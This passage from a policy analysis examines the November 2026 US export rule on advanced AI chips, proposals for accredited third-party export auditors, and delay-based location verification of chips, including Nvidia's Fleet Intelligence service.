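The new control does not cover two kinds of computing power. The first is power used only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, if the supplier files details with BIS. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict this exemption, because it lets such operators continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. The second is power from data centres in the United States. As National Law Review points out, chips there have not been exported,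 so a Chinese company can still rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the control.

### When a customer will not answer

Before shipping, a seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls them, and must be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

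This gives sellers less reason to avoid asking, because a missing file is now enough to raise the presumption. But a convincing lie doesn't raise it. An operator that provides a plausible list of false customers protects its supplier better than an honest one that says it doesn't know. Hsu got past Lenovo's compliance team by naming false end users. The seller doesn't have to check the data centre's answers on site, though it must still ask more if there are ordinary red flags.

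The duty continues after delivery. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs permission, even though the chips have not moved. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this in writing. Only the operator can see such a change, so compliance depends on the operator acting on the warning.

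Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stress that applying by then is not enough. BIS took an average of 76 days to process applications in the first half of 2025. At that speed, an operator that applied on 1 December would get a decision on 15 February. The rule applies the deadline to a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the phrase. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes more than 12 million TPP as a reasonable reading.

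BIS also now says that the 2023 ban on supplying chips "for" Chinese companies always covered data centres in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Given BIS's old advice on rented computing power, many exporters probably read the 2023 rule more narrowly. A company that relied on the narrower reading now has to decide whether to report sales it thought were legal.

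### Five countries and a monthly report

The other main part of the November rule depends much less on what a seller knows. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the buyer intends. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS.

Under the change, a lawful seller has to describe a sale in a licence application before shipping. This gives BIS a record of sales that its export filings miss, such as a server sent straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. If the requirement had existed in 2024, the sellers that supplied Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, would have had to apply before they shipped.

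Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sales to BIS each month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, and is due on the first business day of the next month. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

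The reports have two weaknesses. They arrive after the chips do, and a sale made on 1 December need not be reported to BIS until 4 January. National Law Review's list of their contents also includes the product code but no serial numbers, so the reports, like a bare count of chips, don't identify individual chips.

The exemption also relies on a company's nationality. Hao Global, the shell company in Operation Gatekeeper, was based in Texas. A similar company that claimed to be the end user of servers in Malaysia could qualify on paper, and BIS would receive a report naming it up to a month later. BIS had even less information when Hsu made the purchases, which looked like domestic sales. The new rule doesn't cover domestic sales or add a destination licence for Taiwan, where Flying Tiger placed its order.

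### The checks on chip factories

Export rules can also fail at the foundry, if a customer lies to get a forbidden design made. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found silicon made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the American authorities and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, a step that requires no criminal charge.

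TSMC had the design in its own factory and could measure the chip, but those measurements could not show whom it was for. The same month, BIS introduced its presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted accelerators. A foundry or packager could rebut this if the designer was approved or authorised, or if the chip had a low transistor count.

Under the November rule, a chip's transistor count no longer exempts it if the designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in an embargoed country, another country that already needed licences, or one of the five newly added countries. The designer now generally has to be approved or authorised. Foundries therefore have to check the designer's location and ownership separately, because a designer with an office in Europe may have a parent in Shanghai.

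Under a second change, a foundry or packager now needs a licence to hand over an upper-tier accelerator, whatever its destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Israel is not among the partner countries whose designers can be authorised, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight.

These changes would make Sophgo's alleged method harder to repeat. A foundry's statement about a chip's size is no longer enough to clear a Chinese designer's chip, and BIS itself decides whom to approve. But a front company that hides its Chinese parent and poses as a designer from a partner country could still get past a foundry that failed to discover who owned it. The check now depends on who the designer is rather than on a measurement the foundry could make itself, and the foundry is left to find the disguised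 Chinese designers.

### Whose word each duty rests on

| Duty | Who performs it | Who sees the result | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the H200's speed and memory | Applicant | BIS | American laboratory, on a sample |
| Certify the 50% cap and American supply | Applicant | BIS | BIS, by methods it chooses |
| Screen remote users of H200s in China | Chinese buyer | Applicant and BIS | BIS, with Beijing's help for any visit |
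| Screen a foreign data centre's customers | Data centre operator | Seller, and BIS on request | No one routinely |
| Add up the TPP rented to Chinese companies | Data centre operator | BIS, if the operator applies for a licence | No one routinely |
| Warn recipients about later changes of use | Seller | Recipient | No one routinely |
| Apply for a licence for the five countries | Seller | BIS and other departments | BIS, before shipment |
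| Report monthly on American-owned recipients | Seller | BIS | BIS, after shipment, if it chooses |
| Claim the recommender exemption | Seller | BIS | BIS, if it chooses |
| Establish who designed a chip and who owns the designer | Foundry or packager | BIS, through approvals and reports | BIS for approved designers, the foundry for others |
| Count a chip's transistors, where this still suffices | Foundry or approved packager | BIS on request | No one routinely |

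Only the first duty requires a check by someone outside both the companies and the government. That check covers the chip's speed, which no seller in the smuggling cases got wrong. The licence for the five countries is the strongest of the other checks because BIS can refuse it before anything ships. BIS's decision still depends largely on what the seller has learned from the buyer. BIS can investigate further itself, but it has the same small number of officers abroad as before.

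For most of the other duties, the rules changed the point at which a company must certify its compliance in writing. This has some value even without routine verification, because a false certification to BIS identifies the company that made it and is easier to prosecute than a failure to ask a question.

### Objections and first effects

Nvidia lobbied against the limits on remote access, arguing that they would end up hurting the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The administration had defended the H200 sales with similar reasoning, saying that American chips discourage Chinese rivals such as Huawei from catching up. The argument has some force, since Beijing's limits on H200 imports show how much it wants domestic suppliers to succeed. But the argument is about whether to sell to China at all, and it doesn't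 explain why sellers should know less about who uses the chips they have sold.

Lawyers' objections are more practical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have to rewrite contracts, because existing agreements may not entitle them to ask what their customers' customers do. It also expects them to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all of those customers. Malaysian operators that signed confidentiality agreements will have particular trouble. This work is a real burden, including for honest operators, but it is needed to get information that nobody managed to obtain in the Megaspeed case.

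The most serious objection is about BIS's authority. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to regulate a service, the rental of computing power, although Congress gave BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. The bill has passed the House, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, but has not become law. BIS can answer that the rule controls the chips and treats a change in their use as a transfer. If a court rejected that reading, the duties on data centres already holding chips would be the most vulnerable. The licence for the five countries would be safer because it rests on BIS's ordinary power over shipments.

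Before the rule arrived, Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity at overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report of 12 November cited by The Tech Portal. After the announcement, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion.

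Singapore said it was studying the details and exploring "trusted access" for its companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts a two-tier market there, in which local operators need licences and American cloud companies are exempt. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and CNA reported that analysts had warned closer scrutiny could slow an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021.

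The effect on Nvidia's sales is in dispute. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Kress told investors that total revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, Nvidia loses little by turning away a doubtful buyer, and most of its compliance cost comes from asking buyers for information.

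## Would outside auditors do better than company staff?

Since November 2026, a foreign data centre operator has had to describe its customers to its chip supplier, but nobody routinely checks the description. BIS has too few officers to do it, and a supplier that finds a problem may lose the sale. BIS does not yet accredit private auditors for this work, but researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, want it to.

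### Who would hire the auditors?

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposes that importers, such as a data centre company in Johor, hire an accredited firm to keep track of the chips they buy. BIS would accredit the firm, approve its audit plan and penalise it if it failed to carry out that plan. For AI chips, the auditor would mainly confirm that the declared buyer still had them, using random site visits and any cheaper method it could devise. The auditor would have to report evidence of a violation to BIS, whereas a company that finds its own violation can stay silent and risk a larger penalty.

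BIS could require outside audits as a condition of licences, or create a licence exception for sales that an approved auditor oversees. Buyers would like the exception because they wouldn't have to wait for a licence, but BIS would no longer be able to refuse those sales before shipment.

Aarne and Grunewald would let large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, new specialist firms and manufacturers compete to do the audits. Including manufacturers is a mistake, because Nvidia could then audit the buyers of its own chips, the same arrangement that produced an incomplete count at Megaspeed.

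The closest existing example of outside auditing is in Saudi Arabia. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes the firm's role as the Commerce-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, where the controls come from the conditions of a BIS licence. The firm argues that governments should make such a role permanent, and it discloses its own interest in the matter. It does not settle how to accredit the consultants, control their conflicts of interest or divide liability.

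### Six ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods they think could start within about a year. In the simplest method, the auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through the shipping papers, comparing documents that BIS can already demand. The papers often lead only as far as a foreign reseller, whose records an American auditor cannot demand, so this method mainly tests direct sales.

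Before a visit, the data centre sends the auditor its inventory, rack map and delivery logs. The auditor counts the machines, reads the serial numbers of a random sample and compares them with the records. Because a smuggler can forge a sticker, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, the auditor should also switch on some of the chips and have them prove their identity with the secret key stored in the hardware.

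An auditor can inspect a data centre remotely through a live video walkthrough. A staff member carries the camera while the auditor chooses the aisle, the rack and the server to open. The auditor also asks for unpredictable actions, such as holding up a code the auditor has just issued, because these are hard to fake with a recording. Video generated by AI in real time could still deceive the auditor, so the camera should also sign its footage with the time and place.

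Alternatively, BIS or an auditor could pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. This would add little to normal maintenance. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips each year. An owner who had sent a requested chip to Shenzhen would have to smuggle it back within two days. BIS would first have to build the registry, and these offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica.

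An auditor can also examine whether a seller vetted its customers properly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring sellers to report on every customer that buys more than a set number of restricted chips in 12 months. Each report would cover the customer's owners, sites and intended use, and explain how the seller resolved any red flags. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers the seller had left out.

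The weakness of an audit is that a file can be complete but false. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to audits and points out that end-use certificates are essentially buyers' statements about themselves. An auditor reading Lenovo's file on Hao Global might have found it complete.

The last method measures how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer, using its allocation logs and bills:

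Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A customer that runs 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed for 30 days performs about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The November rule limits the capacity an operator provides, not the work its customers do, so an auditor enforcing it could ignore how heavily and how long the chips are used. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which exceeds the limit of 12 million even if they are idle.

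Ansari thinks such records are usable now, but they cover only one provider at a time. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators without crossing the threshold at any of them. Auditors would notice only if the providers shared data, as banks do to detect fraud.

| Method | Authors' rating | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping papers | Low | Forged papers, obscure resellers |
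| Matching serial numbers on site | High | Replicas, undeclared sites |
| Live video walkthrough | Medium | Staged or generated video |
| Short-notice return of a chip | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Audit of customer checks | Medium | False answers, unreported customers |
| Audit of cloud capacity | Medium | Orders split among providers |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. "High" means they think state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smugglers would all find a method hard to evade. The rating for return requests is especially uncertain, because they know of no inspection system that uses such requests.

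### Sixty chips out of ten thousand

An auditor can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips, but 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. Each chip sampled has a 95 per cent chance of being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

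The sample an auditor needs depends mostly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would work equally well. If only ten of the 10,000 chips had gone, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 for the same confidence. Sampling therefore works for detecting the large diversions that prosecutors have described, but would usually miss the theft of a single server.

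The auditor has to draw the 60 chips separately, because an H100 server holds eight chips and smugglers tend to take whole servers. Reading every serial number in eight servers saves time and collects 64 numbers, but the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list. If the operator deletes the 500 missing chips from the list before handing it over, the auditor can sample only from the remaining 9,500, which are all there, and won't discover the loss however large the sample is.

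Nvidia faced this problem at Megaspeed, where it counted about 50,000 fewer chips than the 136,000 Bloomberg found in customs data. If every chip on Nvidia's list was in place, an auditor sampling from that list would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who drew ten chips at random from all 136,000 and looked for them in the same data centres would have had about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A missing chip would not have proved diversion, but someone would have had to ask where it was before Nvidia declared everything in place.

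The auditor should get its list of chips from the companies that shipped them, not from the operator under inspection. Nvidia and the server makers have the serial numbers, and BIS's records are too incomplete to use.

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, and its inspectors did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to use all the available information about a country to judge it. Doing the same for chips would mean comparing inspection results with customs data, electricity use and bank loans.

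### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Until 2009, every plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their certificates.

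The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 continued as before. For the 233 plants, the researchers made four changes:

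- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges': 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the last.

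Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard, and many of the false figures fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, false passes were 80 per cent less common. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the payment system caused much of the lying, and that replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant that can choose its auditor will prefer a lenient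 one even if someone re-checks the readings.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Proposed export audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The importer |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | The importer |
| Who accredits | The regulator | The regulator | BIS |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Independent colleges | BIS, against the approved plan |

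Aarne and Grunewald's plan resembles the old Gujarat system in the two rows about money. BIS could fix this by assigning auditors from its accredited list and paying them from a levy on each chip. Based on Aarne and Grunewald's estimate of inspection costs, the levy would be about $2.50 per chip per year, though BIS would probably need Congress's permission to collect it.

The Gujarat result may not carry over completely. Auditors there who filed a false reading usually knew it was false or had never taken a reading, whereas an honest chip auditor may be fooled by convincing replicas. Random assignment removes the auditor's reason to lie but doesn't make the auditor harder to fool. Unannounced re-checks would help with both problems.

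### When a few clients provide most of the income

An auditor's independence also depends on how easily it can replace a client. *Contagious Deregulation* studies audit reports on American federal grants from 1997 to 2022, a period in which the government stopped requiring audits of smaller grants. Auditors that lost clients as a result became more lenient towards the larger clients they kept. Chip auditors could face the same pressure from the start, since a few large data centre companies buy many of the chips. An auditor that reported one of them could lose a large part of its income.

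Outside auditors do not always find more violations than a company's own staff. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a global clothing brand that inspected working conditions at its suppliers, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones. But a clothing brand pays its suppliers and can replace a bad one, while Nvidia's inspectors check paying customers and put revenue at risk when they find a problem. Company staff are probably the better choice when the company wants to know about violations, and the Megaspeed record gives little sign that Nvidia did.

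### Is G42's framework independent?

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, proposes a different kind of assurance for governments, with evidence coming from the data centre itself. In February 2026 it announced its "intent to develop" a framework for the American chips it operates, as The National (2026) reported. According to G42, the system would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, and would track computing use with cryptography.

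The chips run inside what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which restricts and logs access, screens staff and separates controlled machines from others. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, credits G42 with pioneering the environment and describes it as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. The American and Emirati governments guided its development. Alvarez & Marsal cite it as proof that verification need not slow a project, but members of their team helped build it while working for another firm.

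The framework is not independent oversight, because G42 runs the system, employs its operators and produces the data. G42's announcement names no outside auditor. Government officials may learn more from a continuous feed than from an annual visit, but they still depend on G42 to connect every chip to the feed, so the incomplete-list problem applies here too.

BIS has also reduced its own leverage. Since 10 July 2026, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence (Squire Patton Boggs, *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*). Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep this status. Until then, BIS no longer decides on each shipment, although its bans on certain users and uses still apply. BIS could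 have made an outside audit a condition of the exemption, as Aarne and Grunewald's plan would.

### Cost, secrecy and foreign law

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 per visit, which seems too little to fly inspectors abroad and have them open servers. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be $25 a year for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

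Alvarez & Marsal gives a much higher figure for a full system of access controls, monitoring and outside review. It expects the system to take 12 to 36 months to set up and to cost a single-digit percentage of a large project's total budget. The firm sells this kind of work, but its estimate also covers much more than counting chips. It considers the shortage of skilled people the main constraint, because few understand export law, cloud systems and AI security together. BIS would also need staff to run the accreditation scheme. Aarne and Grunewald estimate a team of 6 to 14, with high uncertainty.

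Data centres will object that auditors could expose trade secrets. This concern is fairly easy to address for location checks, since an auditor needs serial numbers and rack positions but not customers' data. Checks on use are harder because, as Alvarez & Marsal note, inspecting customers' inputs and outputs conflicts with confidentiality agreements and with data protection law in Europe and the Gulf. Usage logs and bills reveal less, and an auditor could report to BIS only the customers who exceed a limit. An operator may also be more willing to show its customer list to an auditor bound to secrecy than to a chip supplier that sells to its competitors.

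Foreign law is the hardest obstacle, because a private auditor has no more right to enter a building in Johor than a BIS officer has. BIS would have to make access a condition of selling the chips and cut off future supply to importers that refuse. That threat works on companies that want to keep buying chips, but it is weak against a company that plans to disappear after it gets them.

A host government can also stop a regulator from inspecting auditors. *Do Chinese Firms Respond to U.S. Regulation with Compliance Shopping?* (Donley, Jiang and Reichelt) studies Chinese companies whose local auditors were inaccessible to the American regulator that oversees company auditors. If the same happened with chips, BIS could accredit an auditor and read its reports but have no way to re-check its work. BIS would therefore need the host government to agree to re-checks before accrediting auditors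 there. Singapore would be a sensible place to start because it has offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore.

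## Can a chip prove where it is?

Delay-based location verification times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, which shows the maximum distance the chip can be from each server. A server in Singapore can check chips in a Johor data centre this way over the internet, every hour if necessary, as long as the owner keeps them connected. An auditor would need permission to enter the data centre to check them in person.

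GPS is poorly suited to data centres. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and they are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked them for about $200. A GPS receiver also reports its own position, so officials would be relying on a device controlled by the person they suspect. A signal's travel time is harder to falsify, because nothing travels faster than light.

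### Timing a signed reply

An unsigned technical plan with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how such a system could work. In outline:

1. The chip connects to a trusted server, known as a landmark, and proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the hardware. This proof is called attestation.
2. The landmark notes the time and sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
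3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion only ever adds delay.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the system combines their results to find the region where the chip must be.

The random number stops anyone from preparing a reply in advance. An AI chip usually cannot handle the network connection itself, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages along. Designers have to make sure this processor cannot sign the messages in the chip's place.

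The round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms), two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away, with the division by two because the signal travels out and back. The chip could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China.

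| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

In practice, a chip in Johor would take a few milliseconds to reply, because network equipment and signing the reply add to the travel time. A chip in Shanghai can't reply in less than 38 ms over fibre, however good its connection.

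Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, so a cautious official would use the last column. That makes the test almost impossible to beat by speeding up the signal, but also harder for honest owners to pass. When IAPS tried the stricter speed on real network timings, it judged that the test might fail to confirm the location of honest owners' chips more than half the time.

### Fast replies and slow replies

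A chip's fast reply is strong evidence that it is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. In an example from IAPS, a signal's round trip from Seoul takes about 356 ms on average to Shanghai and about 349 ms to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

The same readings can therefore come from an honest owner and from a smuggler:

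| Where the chip is | What the landmark in Singapore receives | What officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, with a good connection | A valid reply after 5 ms | The chip is not in China |
| Johor, with a poor connection | A valid reply after 45 ms | Nothing definite |
| Shanghai, connected | A valid reply after 45 ms | Nothing definite |
| A warehouse in Johor, still in its box | No reply | Nothing definite |
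| Shanghai, disconnected | No reply | Nothing definite |

Only a chip outside China can produce the first row, so the system is more useful if owners have to prove where their chips are. An honest operator in Johor can improve its connection or ask for a closer landmark, but neither would help someone whose chips are in Shanghai. BIS could give owners a deadline and visit those that miss it. The rule of November 2026 similarly presumes the worst of a data centre that won't identify its customers.

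The test's margin also depends on distance from the border. Singapore and Malaysia, which feature in many of the alleged diversions, are far enough from China to leave a wide margin. Seoul is only about 600 kilometres from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 ms. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need one within 1 ms. IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion.

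Landmarks can improve their estimates by timing one another, since the distances between them are known. Studies cited in the unsigned plan used this method to locate machines to within about 100 kilometres, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), the American study, reached that accuracy over a large part of the area it covered. The calibration curve that makes the estimates more precise is drawn to contain only about 95 per cent of the observed distances, so some chips are farther away than their reply times suggest. The plan therefore recommends comparing readings over hours or days before anyone accuses an owner.

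False alarms would probably come in large batches, because all the chips in a building share a network connection. One bad route could flag 5,000 chips at once, but officials would have only one site to ask about.

### Silent chips, copied keys and dishonest servers

The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. That would have been a serious gap at Megaspeed, where Nvidia said it had found in warehouses the chips that were missing from its count. Smugglers can also keep a chip in China offline and still use it to train models.

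A chip's failure to reply is informative only if officials know that it should be replying. IAPS therefore recommends a central registry of chips, their owners and their declared locations, as do Avellar and Grunewald. With such a registry, BIS could have seen how many of the 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's customs records had never replied, and sent inspectors to ask about them. The unsigned plan would also require owners to report events such as a chip's resale or retirement, so that these don't look like diversion.

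The chip also has to keep its key secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key, which would let another machine impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors would still have to open the server to look for that evidence.

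Officials must also trust the landmark servers. A compromised server could report false times, and the risk is greater if it is in a country whose government wants to hide the chips. Using several servers with different operators makes deception harder. BFT-PoLoc is designed to stay accurate when some participants lie.

Like a site visit, even a perfect location reading does not show who is using a chip over the network.

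### The prototype and the price

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of location verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a landmark network would not need its own buildings.

They put the cost of developing the firmware (the software built into a device) at under $1 million. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. IAPS originally expected the whole scheme to cost less than $1 million for several years, but the estimate has grown as researchers have thought about how many servers they would need. The cost is still small for the industry. At the illustrative profit of $20,000 per chip used earlier, the profit on 625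 chips would pay for a year of the largest network.

It is less certain how soon chips could verify their location. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS has estimated that a software version could take as little as six months.

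### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a product for this purpose, though it did not begin as an enforcement tool. In 2025 it announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data centres manage large numbers of chips. The service tracks power use, how busy the chips are, memory bandwidth, overheating, errors and the health of the links between chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the service had become generally available for free.

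The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program reads this data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechSpot adds that the operator's dashboard shows where the chips are. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says the software contains no kill switch, a means of disabling a chip remotely.

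Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, can also prove through the service that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Nvidia does not offer this check for its older Hopper chips, such as the H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit comes from the service, not the chip.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a method that times messages to its own servers, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. If the dashboard relies on an address that the operator typed in, attestation would prove that the chip is genuine but not where it is. IAPS considers internet addresses unreliable for verifying location because a determined owner can disguise them.

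In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol their chips in the service if they wanted to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Partners get preferential access to new chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The rule does not cover every foreign buyer, so a university or manufacturer that runs its own servers appears to be exempt.

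Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Nvidia has not announced a start date, the chip generations covered or the consequences for companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

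### When the seller runs the check

Nvidia is well placed to do this work because it designs the chips, writes their software and knows many of their serial numbers. It can put conditions in sales contracts without any foreign government's permission, and it can withhold future supplies. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia dropped half of the Asian companies it had approved in advance to buy its chips, Infobae reported.

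But Nvidia would also decide where to put the landmark servers, how slowly a chip may reply, and how long it may go without replying before someone investigates. Each choice affects how many customers Nvidia has to investigate and possibly lose, whereas a government agency would have no sales at stake.

Access to the data is a separate problem. By default, customers do not have to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the American government, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Infobae. The data is stored on Nvidia's cloud, but it may be that only the customer has permission to open it. An Nvidia spokesman had earlier said that regulators would contact users directly for the data. In November Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to prove where their chips are during BIS audits. On either account, BIS can see the data only by requesting it from the company it suspects.

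The default has a legitimate purpose, since customers don't want a supplier watching their operations. It also keeps Nvidia from seeing a chip reply from the wrong place, and seeing that would give the company "knowledge" under the EAR. The software can make up for the weakness of self-assessment only if someone other than the customer looks at the results.

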